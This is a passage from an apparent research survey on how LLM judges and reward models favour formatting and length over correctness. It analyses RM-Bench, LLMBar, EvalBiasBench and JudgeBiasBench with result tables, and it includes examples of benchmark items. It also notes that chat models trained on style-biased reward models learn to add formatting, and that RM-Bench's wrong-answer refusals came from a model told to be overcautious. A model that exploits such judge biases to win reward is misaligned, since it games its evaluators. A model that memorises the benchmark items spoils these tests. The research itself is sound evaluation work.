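Still, the study has more readers and more pairs than Soumik's, and makes the objection hard to dismiss. For short questions, a preference for lists seems to roughly match what readers want. That would justify choosing the list when two answers say the same thing, but not choosing a list with a mistake over correct prose, a case neither study tested.

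### One pattern at a time

Markdown answers combine headers, lists and bold text, so comparing them with prose can't show which of these matters. *From Lists to Emojis* had already tested them separately in 2024. For each of six patterns, the researchers took 200 answers from several open chat models that contained the pattern and made a copy of each with the pattern removed. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

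| Judge | Type | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | Trained to write verdicts | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model | Trained on pairs | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
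| FsfairX | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | Reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | Chat model used as a scorer | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

With 200 pairs, a win rate within about 7 points of 50% could be due to chance. Because ties count as half, a win rate w converts to Soumik's signed score as b = 2w − 1. GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% win rate for bold therefore converts to +0.79, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for markdown as a whole.

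Six of the seven judges clearly preferred bold text, but their other preferences mostly differed. FsfairX, for example, favored lists and strongly disfavored emoji. A single figure for "style bias" would hide such differences.

The readability objection is also stronger for some patterns than others. Bold can guide a reader to the main point, and a list can separate the steps of a recipe. It's harder to see how an exclamation mark makes an answer more useful, yet GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with one 80.5% of the time. The researchers also compared preferred and rejected answers in several existing datasets. People and GPT-4 both favored bold and lists, GPT-4 usually more strongly, but only GPT-4 favored emoji and links. Those answers differed in content, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the edited pairs.

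In a further experiment, the team showed that a small amount of data can create such a preference. They deleted every example with the target patterns from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists 51% of the time and bold 57.5%. Then they added pairs that differed only in the pattern, with the patterned version labelled better. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold to 88%. Chat models used more bold text and lists after training on the reward models' scores, whether or not the reward model had been trained on the added pairs.

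### Scoring one answer at a time

In most of these tests, the judge says which of two answers is better. This setup could create a preference by itself, because a judge that sees two equally good answers side by side may base its verdict on any difference between them.

Reward models also show the effect, even though they score each answer separately. FsfairX and ArmoRM scored the bold version higher in more than 95% of cases. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference. A reward model that adds 0.01 to the score of every answer with bold text will score the bold version higher 100% of the time when the content is equal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the bold answer only a 50.25% chance of winning, and almost any real difference in quality would outweigh it.

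The evidence for prompted judges is less direct. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score single answers from 1 to 10. For each of 50 questions, they compared a clean answer with altered versions, two of which were more elaborate or wordier. The extra material did not generally raise scores. GPT-4o's average, for instance, fell from 9.12 for the clean answers to 8.78 for the wordy ones.

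The study had no markdown condition, and its design left little room for formatting to raise scores. Gao and colleagues chose questions whose clean answers GPT-4o had already scored near the top of the scale. They also sent each altered version back for rewriting until GPT-4o gave it at least 9. Whole-number scores might also fail to show a slight preference for one layout, because both versions could still get a 9.

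*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares scoring answers separately with choosing between them, using ordinary pairs of answers instead of restyled ones. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither judge scored one side significantly higher overall. When asked to compare the same answers, they still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. Forcing a choice can evidently produce a winner even when the difference between the answers is tiny or nonexistent.

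In Soumik's study, the judges could call a tie, yet two of them chose markdown on all ten mathematics questions in both orders. Unstable verdicts can't explain these results, the strongest in the study, but a consistent preference can still be small. If the same judges scored the markdown and prose answers separately, on a fine enough scale, the scores would show how many points the formatting adds.

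## RM-Bench: every answer in three styles

Pairs with equal content show which layout a judge prefers, but not whether that preference can outweigh a mistake. Testing that requires one answer to be wrong and both answers to come in plain and rich versions. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built such a test set, *RM-Bench*. They released it in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Researchers still use it to test new reward models.

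One RM-Bench example is a question about Schrödinger's cat, which in a thought experiment is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer calls this an illustration of quantum superposition. The wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong answer also had a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66, so the added phrase raised the score by much more than the error had lowered it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer has about a 46% chance of beating this longer wrong answer.

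### Where the errors come from

RM-Bench has 1,327 pairs in four domains, and the wrong answers arise differently in each.

| Domain | Pairs | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o | The same answer with a factual error that GPT-4o inserted |
| Mathematics | 529 | GPT-4o | Another GPT-4o attempt that failed |
| Code | 228 | GPT-4o | Another GPT-4o attempt that failed |
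| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | GPT-4o helps | GPT-4o, told to be overcautious, refuses |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | GPT-4o refuses | A different model complies |

For chat, the team took prompts from AlpacaEval and removed those that don't call for factual knowledge. Annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered copy really contained an error. If either check failed, the team dropped the prompt.

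For mathematics and code, GPT-4o made the errors without being asked to. It tried each problem several times, and the team paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The team checked mathematics attempts against reference answers and code attempts with unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known results. As in JudgeBench, two separate attempts can also differ in style, whereas the answers in a chat pair may differ by only one fact.

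The safety pairs work differently. Some prompts only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game, and there the correct answer is the helpful one. Others are truly harmful, and the correct answer is a refusal. GPT-4o usually would not write the harmful answers, so the team used an open model without safety training to write them. The two answers in each of these 284 pairs therefore come from different models, which RM-Bench was meant to avoid. They also differ obviously, since one refuses and the other doesn't.

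The paper lists 129 chat pairs in its table but 183 in its text. Later papers that use the test, including *RM-R1* (2025), report 129. But the chat accuracies in the original paper's appendix correspond to whole numbers of pairs only if there were 183, so the 2024 scores seem to come from a slightly larger version of the test.

### Nine comparisons from one pair

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with plenty of markdown, and Liu and colleagues use these as the richest version. They asked GPT-4o to remove the markdown without changing the content, producing a detailed plain-text answer, and then to summarise that into a concise one. The markdown and plain versions sometimes differ in more than formatting. In the safety pairs, the markdown versions average more than twice as many tokens as the plain ones, and a later section covers how this affects the results.

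Each pair now has three correct answers and three wrong ones. A judge compares every correct version with every wrong version, which makes nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed, plain | Wrong: detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

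Easy accuracy averages the three style-aligned cells, where the correct answer has the richer presentation. Hard accuracy averages the three style-opposed cells, where the incorrect answer does, and Normal accuracy averages the three where the styles match. The overall score is the mean of these three accuracies. The four domains have equal weight, so the 129 chat pairs count as much as the 529 mathematics pairs.

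A judge that always picked the more elaborately styled answer would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. On Normal, where both answers have the same style, it would have to guess and would score about 50%. Its overall score would also be about 50%, the same as for guessing throughout. A judge that always picked the plainer answer would have the same overall score, with its Easy and Hard scores reversed.

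The Hard score reflects level of detail as well as formatting. In one of its three pairings, a concise correct answer is paired with a detailed wrong one, and neither uses markdown. In another, the wrong answer is more detailed and also uses markdown. Only the third tests markdown at the same level of detail, pairing a correct answer in plain text with a wrong one in markdown. A low Hard score could therefore come entirely from a preference for long answers.

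### What the gap between Easy and Hard measures

A simple model helps with reading the scores. Suppose a judge adds a bonus b for the richer presentation, and let d be the correct answer's lead before any bonus. The judge picks the correct answer when

Easy: d + b > 0

Normal: d > 0

Hard: d − b > 0

For Schrödinger's cat, d was 0.01 and the extra phrase added 0.19, so the judge got the matched pair right and the Hard pair wrong. If the correct answer had led by 0.5, the judge would have gotten both right.

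So the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy depends on how strongly the judge favors rich presentation and how well it detects the error. The gap can narrow because the judge is less swayed by style or because it is better at mathematics. Normal accuracy helps to tell these apart, because the style bonus cancels out when both answers have the same style.

### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These are some of them, with all figures in percent:

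| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

Skywork had the best overall score, yet its accuracy on the Hard pairs was 46.6%, worse than guessing. (This is the figure in the paper's abstract, which is not an average over models.) The Tülu model comes closest to judging by style alone. It could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the styles matched, and it picked the answer with the richer style in about six of every seven pairs when the styles differed.

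The domain scores are more revealing than the totals:

| | Skywork: Easy | Normal | Hard | SOLAR: Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 44.5 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 56.0 | 50.2 | 42.5 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 82.0 | 94.1 |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 46.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 |

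The safety domain raises Skywork's Hard score. Its average across chat, mathematics and code is only 31%, so in those domains it chose the long, formatted wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time. Skywork presumably favored long, formatted answers in the safety pairs too, but the difference between helping and refusing was large enough to outweigh that. Errors in mathematics and code are harder to see.

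Nemotron-340B-Reward should have an advantage here because it scores correctness and verbosity separately, but taking length out of a score doesn't help much if the model can't find the mistake. When Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores, correctness separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In mathematics and code, the two groups overlapped heavily.

### A high Hard score can be a bias too

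SOLAR has by far the best Hard accuracy in the first table, but its Easy accuracy is 12 points lower. A judge that ignored style would do equally well on both. In the simple model, SOLAR's bonus b is negative, meaning that it tends to favor plainer answers. This helps it on Hard pairs, where the plainer answer is always the correct one.

In mathematics, for example, SOLAR got 52.3% of the matched pairs right, close to guessing. It still scored 60.0% on Hard, more than double Skywork's 28.4%, although Skywork was clearly better at spotting errors. On harmful prompts, SOLAR chose correctly in 88.4% of pairs with matched styles, but its preference for plainer answers led it to choose the harmful answer more than half the time when the refusal was more elaborate. In code, however, SOLAR leaned slightly towards the richer answers.

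SOLAR and BTRM-Qwen2-7B have opposite preferences but nearly the same overall score, 64.8% and 64.9%. On Hard accuracy alone, SOLAR would look twice as good.

Training data doesn't fully determine which style a model favours. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of Tülu trained on the same human preference dataset, HH-RLHF. One was an ordinary reward model. The other was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model can score an answer by how much more likely it is to produce that answer than the model it started from. The two had similar Normal accuracy, 61.4% and 63.0%, but the reward model scored 69.2% on Easy and 49.7% on Hard, while the DPO model scored 53.6% and 69.6%.

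A reward model's overall score can also improve while the model comes to rely more on style. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer. With the small model Phi-3.5 as the base, the overall score rose from 58.0% to 59.8%. Normal accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0%, so the new version was better at finding errors. But Easy accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2% while Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, so it was also more easily swayed by presentation.

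Trying to raise the Hard score can lower the Easy score. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data, which raised the Hard score by 14.2 points but lowered the Easy score by 14.0. A later section covers such methods.

### Do the scores matter for training?

A good test of reward models should predict how well other models perform after being trained with them. Liu and colleagues checked this with four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. Each reward model had a matching chat model, which was trained to earn high scores from it using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The base model and settings were the same for all four.

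The team compared the reward models' RM-Bench scores with the chat models' results on mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07). With RewardBench scores instead, it was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

These figures favor RM-Bench, but only weakly. The p-values match a sample of twelve data points, which fits four models on three kinds of task. With twelve points, the usual 95% range is about −0.03 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.55, and about −0.41 to 0.70 for a correlation of 0.21. These ranges overlap so much that the second test could easily be as good a predictor as the first. The ranges are also too narrow, because three results from the same model are not independent. Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers mostly share a format. That's reasonable, but being free to choose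 a measure for each task makes a high correlation easier to get.

Liu and colleagues also looked at whether biased reward models produce chat models that rely on style, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test that can adjust its scores for length and markdown. Chat models held up better under the adjustment if their reward model had higher Hard accuracy in chat. However, three of the four reward models scored between 12.6% and 20.2% on that measure and the fourth scored 52.8%, so most of the trend depends on one model. They caution that their correlations may not hold for other base models or training methods.

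### How far the gap has closed

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the best published scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs and used human labels, language models and earlier reward models to select 26 million for training. An experimental version also learned from discarded pairs with the labels reversed. Their models are ordinary reward models with at most 8 billion parameters.

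Other judges reason in writing before they decide. *ReasonGRM* (2025) reports the three accuracies for one of them, RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B. The table also includes two reward models from 2026 papers, both trained on far less data: the unmodified Gemma 2 model in *Patterning in Practice* and the version of AdaJudge built on Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
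| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, reasons first | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
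| AdaJudge on Qwen3-8B (2026) | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 50.5 |

By its reported scores, the top Skywork-V2 model has cut the gap from 42 points to 4, but Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, doubts that the scores reflect ability alone. The RM-Bench questions and answers have been public since 2024, and the Skywork team did not release its training data, so outsiders can't check for overlap. Wang also found it odd that Llama 3.1 8B did so much better than the newer Qwen3 8B. Wang puts the difference on RM-Bench at 13.4 points, but that figure uses the version trained with reversed pairs. When both models are trained on the same 26 million pairs, the difference is 10.2 points overall and 16.4 on Hard. The smaller models in the series don't show this difference, since Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B both score about 68% on Hard.

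Wang tested for overfitting on JudgeBench, where the general-knowledge prompts end with an instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which answer is correct. Four Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, while the version with reversed pairs lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. The test used 154 pairs from JudgeBench, not RM-Bench, but it is still a good reason to give more weight to the 26-million-pair models. The 26-million-pair Llama model lost the least of the five, though this test can't rule out overlap with RM-Bench.

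Presentation still affects even those models. The Llama version gets 5.0% of the Normal pairs wrong and 13.5% of the Hard ones, so it makes 2.7 times as many errors when the wrong answer has the richer presentation. For the original Skywork model, the ratio was 2.1. The newer model makes far fewer errors on both Normal and Hard pairs, and much of its progress on Hard may come from recognising mistakes in answers that the original missed.

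RM-R1 gives better evidence of a weaker preference for style. Its Normal accuracy almost matches that of INF-ORM, a reward model more than twice its size, so the two are about equally good at finding errors when the styles match. But RM-R1 is 16 points ahead on Hard pairs and 6 points behind on Easy pairs, as expected with a smaller bonus b. Reasoning may be the cause, but the two models also differ in base model and training data, and RM-R1 is given both answers together while INF-ORM scores them one at a time.

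A later judge that reasons first has a higher overall score. The 14-billion-parameter judge in *Think Twice* (2025) picks out a few likely problems and then re-examines the answers with those in mind, and it reached 85.9%, against 79.1% for RM-R1. An overall score sets a limit on how bad the Hard score can be. Even if Easy and Normal were both perfect, Hard accuracy would have to be at least

3 × 85.9 − 200 = 57.7

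for this judge. If Hard is also the lowest of the three accuracies, as it usually is, then it can't exceed the overall score, which puts it between 57.7% and 85.9%. The gap between Easy and Hard could therefore be anywhere from nothing to about 42 points, as large as the original Skywork model's. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), from November 2026, likewise reports RM-Bench scores averaged over the three levels, which hides the one comparison that the benchmark was designed to make.

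Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. Liu, Zeng and colleagues listed a Hard accuracy of 62.8% for InternLM2-20B, a 2024 reward model, against 50.7% in the original paper. Scores for prompted judges vary even more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 74.5% overall in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) and 61.0% in *Think Twice*, perhaps because the papers used different prompts or model releases.

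Most of the differences in the table are too large for that to explain. Hard accuracy has risen from below 50% to at least 70% for judges with very large, carefully selected training sets and for at least one that reasons before judging. The Gemma 2 and AdaJudge models, trained on ordinary amounts of preference data, still do worse than guessing when the wrong answer is more richly presented.

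## Other tests that give the worse answer the better presentation

RM-Bench keeps each mistake fixed and changes only how the answers look. Other researchers have used different methods to build pairs in which the worse answer is better presented, and the method affects what we can conclude when a judge picks the wrong answer.

### A good answer to the wrong question

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction is usually the more appealing one.

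One instruction, for example, is to find the surface area of a cube with a side of 4. The better answer is just "96". The worse one explains in full sentences how to find the surface area of any cube and includes the formula, but never gives the number.

That pair is one of 134 that the team made by searching instruction datasets for an instruction similar to the original. The better answer was a weak model's response to the original instruction (the model was LLaMA-7B). The worse answer was the dataset's own reply to the similar instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For 47 more, GPT-4 directly wrote a plausible but unhelpful answer, and the team made the last 46 pairs by hand. One of these asks for a detailed plan for a school science project. The better answer plans an alternative to plastic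 bottles, while the worse one plans a time machine but is written "with a more polished tone and better format".

The team then kept only the hard pairs. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each pair in both orders, and the team discarded any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right. It checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected some of the answers, including LLaMA-7B's, which had originally given the cube's surface area as 144.

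| Judge | 100 ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| ChatGPT, basic prompt | 79.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on AI preferences | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| Agreement between two experts | 90% | 95% |

ChatGPT's 32% is weak evidence because the team had selected pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. The reward models took no part in the selection and still did much worse than guessing, so they must favour something about the worse answers. That may not be formatting, since the worse answers in the published examples stand out mainly for their detail, and Zeng and colleagues did not count headers or bullets. In most of the pairs, a stronger writer also produced the worse answer, which is the reverse of the pattern that gives away the better answer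 in RewardBench. A judge that recognised LLaMA-7B's style and always chose it would do well on many of them.

LLMBar also has no plain version of the worse answer, so bias and error are hard to separate. In another pair, the question is what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the worse answer explains the common idiom "bigger fish to fry" instead. A judge that picks it may have fallen for the confident explanation or misread the question.

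Judges have since improved slowly on the adversarial pairs. GPT-4o scored 79.0% in 2024, better than GPT-4 with the basic prompt but not with the best one. Small judges have gained more. Llama 3 8B scored 44.8% in 2024, while *VERA* (2026), which proposes a way to keep updating a judge, reports 65.0% for a judge of the same size and 70.2% for one with 14 billion parameters. Both do worse than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they are far smaller than today's leading models, so their scores are a poor guide to how the best current judges would do.

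### Looking for the causes of judges' mistakes

Chen and colleagues tested formatting more directly in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). They added rich formatting to answers and measured how much human and model verdicts shifted. According to a summary by Lukassen and colleagues, rich formatting and fake references sway both people and models. If so, formatting may already have influenced the human labels used to measure a judge's bias.

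For *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) ran six judges, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on existing tests such as LLMBar and looked at the pairs the judges got wrong. For each kind of mistake, they guessed which feature had led the judges to choose the worse answer, then tried more examples with that feature. They accepted the feature as a type of bias if most of the judges did worse on those examples.

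This process produced EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs covering six types of bias. Formatting is not one of them, although Park and colleagues had suspected a "format bias." In one pair, the instruction asks for an alternative to an inefficient food delivery system. The better answer proposes one in a short paragraph, and the worse answer gives a bulleted list of general ways to reduce food waste. Judges seemed to prefer the bulleted answer, but the team rejected format bias after further tests. By the team's own rule, this means that bulleted answers did not mislead most of the judges.

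The team gives no figures for those tests, so it's unclear how close the decision was. The result can still be consistent with the strong preference for bold and lists in pairs with equal content, since a formatting bonus that decides ties may be too small to outweigh a serious mistake.

Length can also make the worse answer look better. In one pair, the task is to write a quick adventure story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The worse answer is a long story about a captain, a treasure map and a dragon, and it uses neither word. The better answer is much shorter and uses both. GPT-4o chose the long story.

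| Judge | Length pairs | All 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.6% | 45.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 41.2% | 71.3% |
| Starling-RM-34B (reward model) | 11.8% | 53.8% |

There are only 17 length pairs, each judged in both orders, but a score of 0% or 11.8% is too low to be chance. These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and the large gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggests that the test had already become fairly easy for the strongest models.

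EvalBiasBench also mixes bias with error. One of its bias types is a preference for familiar knowledge, such as the usual meaning of an idiom when the question calls for another reading. Zhou and colleagues class this as a failure of understanding, but they adopt Park and colleagues' rule on length. Park and colleagues found that length began to mislead their own judge when the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, so they kept the two answers within that ratio in every type except length.

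### Moving the formatting to the worse answer

JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in March 2026, covers twelve types of bias. One is "beauty", a preference for attractive formatting even when the content is wrong. To illustrate it, they compare two answers about whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The correct one says only that 0.9 > 0.11. The wrong one has a bold heading and puts the false claim in bold:

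> **Analysis Summary:** After careful calculation: **0.11 > 0.9**

In the example, a judge with beauty bias picks the wrong answer. The example involves wording as well as formatting, since "after careful calculation" would sound reassuring in plain text too. It is also more clear-cut than the actual test pairs, which come from HelpSteer3, a large dataset of human preferences. The worse answer in each pair is the one people liked less, and it may not contain a false statement.

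For the biases that concern an answer's style, the team built the pairs in three steps:

1. It sampled 500 pairs for each type. Except for the length type, it left out pairs whose rejected answer was more than twice as long as the chosen one.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers. It weakened or removed the feature in the chosen answer and added it to the rejected one, with instructions to preserve everything else as far as possible.
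3. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the rewritten pair, and the team kept the pair only if the verdict matched the original human preference.

This left 304 pairs for beauty, 291 for length and 380 for authority (a preference for answers that cite sources). The length limit applies to the answers before rewriting, so an added heading or summary line could still make the rejected answer longer.

The team's measure, the bias sensitivity rate, compares each judge's verdicts before and after the rewrite:

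rate = (verdicts right before and wrong after) / (verdicts right before)

If a judge gets 200 original pairs right and then 40 of those wrong after the rewrite, its rate is 20%. The table shows the rates for 14 of the 18 judges (lower is better).

| Judge | Beauty | Length | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted judges** | | | |
| Kimi K2 | 12.2% | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 30.5% | 5.6% |
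| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 22.5% | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4% | 41.2% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 66.0% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2% | 36.2% | 20.9% |
| **Reward models** | | | |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 15.5% | 3.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 22.2% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| RewardBench 2 model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.2% | 38.2% | 6.3% |
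| RewardBench 2 model, Llama 3.1 8B Base | 38.4% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| RewardBench 2 model, Tülu 3 8B | 40.4% | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 46.8% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 50.2% | 21.4% | 12.4% |

Reward models are more sensitive to formatting than to length. Their average rates are 36% for beauty, 25% for length and 8% for authority. The prompted judges average 24%, 32% and 12%, so they are more sensitive to length. Four other language models, trained specifically to write verdicts, do worse on all three, averaging 50%, 52% and 39%.

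Citations affect every judge in the table much less than formatting does. A reward model that has learned not to reward decorative references may still reward decorative headings. The newer Skywork models have less than half the beauty rate of the older one, which is consistent with their improvement on RM-Bench.

Small differences in the table mean little. A judge that gets about three-quarters of the 304 original beauty pairs right has about 230 verdicts that could change, so a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The gap between Kimi K2 and o4-mini is well within that margin.

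Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to reasoning, but the formatting results don't support this well. Kimi K2, which isn't a reasoning model, has the lowest beauty rate, and Claude's rate is about the same as that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Reasoning can help a judge find a mistake, but it can also give the judge reasons to choose the polished answer. In LLMBar, asking GPT-4 to explain itself before giving a verdict lowered its adversarial accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often leaned further towards the more attractive answer.

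### What the rewriting and filtering do to the rates

The rates count every right verdict that turned wrong, whatever the cause, and some would have changed after any rewrite. Across all twelve types, Qwen3-8B was right on 75.8% of the original pairs, and 22.2% of those right verdicts turned wrong after the changes. Those losses alone would have lowered its accuracy to about 59%, but it was 65.5%. So in roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 pairs, its verdict must have gone from wrong to right after a change meant to mislead it. Verdicts on close pairs may be unstable, or the rewriting may have altered the quality of the answers. Either would also turn some right verdicts wrong, so the rate would overstate the effect of style. The repeated prompts that Lukassen and colleagues used as a baseline avoid part of this problem.

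The filter probably works in the other direction. Zhou and colleagues meant it to remove pairs in which the rewriting had made the worse answer the better one, but it also removes any pair in which the new formatting misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model had the strongest preference for markdown of the five judges in Soumik's content-equal test. The remaining pairs, which did not mislead Gemini, may be easier for other judges too.

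The numbers of surviving pairs give this some support. The filter removed 39% of the beauty pairs but only 21% of the sentiment pairs, where rewriting changed the emotional tone. In both types, Gemini's verdict must have differed from the human label on some of the removed pairs even before the edits. If the two samples were otherwise alike, the formatting edits caused the extra 18 points by changing either the substance of the answers or Gemini's verdict.

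### Two edits at once

In a rewritten pair, the chosen answer loses its formatting and the rejected one gains some. If the verdict changes, the test can't show which edit caused the change or whether one edit alone would have been enough.

Suppose a reward model originally gives the chosen answer 5.0 and the rejected one 4.6. Removing the formatting costs the chosen answer 0.3, and adding it earns the rejected one 0.3:

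| Edit | Chosen | Rejected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.6 | Right |
| Chosen answer made plainer | 4.7 | 4.6 | Right |
| Rejected answer made richer | 5.0 | 4.9 | Right |
| Both | 4.7 | 4.9 | Wrong |

JudgeBiasBench includes only the top and bottom rows of this table. The double edit makes the test more sensitive, but it exaggerates how often formatting one bad answer would change a verdict.

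The cause matters because a judge could reasonably mark down instructions for losing their numbered steps, but rewarding a less accurate answer for a new heading is harder to defend. Running the two missing comparisons, as RM-Bench does, would separate these effects.

If a test gives the richer style only to the worse answer, a judge biased against headers would look robust, the same problem seen in SOLAR's scores on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. Likewise, a test that lengthens only the worse answer would not reveal that a judge marks down padded answers, as the newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested did.

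### Finding style-opposed pairs among real votes

Rewriting an answer always risks changing more than its style. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoided this risk by searching for suitable pairs in a public collection of 140,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. They kept English conversations with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. They then selected pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, but the person voted for the shorter one. Their test set, Arena-StyleConflict, is a sample of 1,000 such pairs.

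"At least as much" includes equal amounts, so two answers with no markdown would qualify. The worse answer is longer in every pair, but it has more markdown in an unknown share of them. Length alone could therefore explain a low score, as with RM-Bench's Hard pairs.

The labels are also less reliable than ordinary Arena votes, because the search selects votes for the shorter answer. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in 300, and that one vote in five goes to the worse answer. The shorter answers then get 240 correct votes and 140 mistaken ones. In a test set made from those 380 pairs, 37% of the labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only 63%.

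The table shows the accuracy of five reward models on this set, on the rewritten pairs for JudgeBiasBench's seven style biases, and on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, before Liu, Miao and colleagues changed the models.

| Reward model | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 22.9% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2% | 70.1% | 48.9% |
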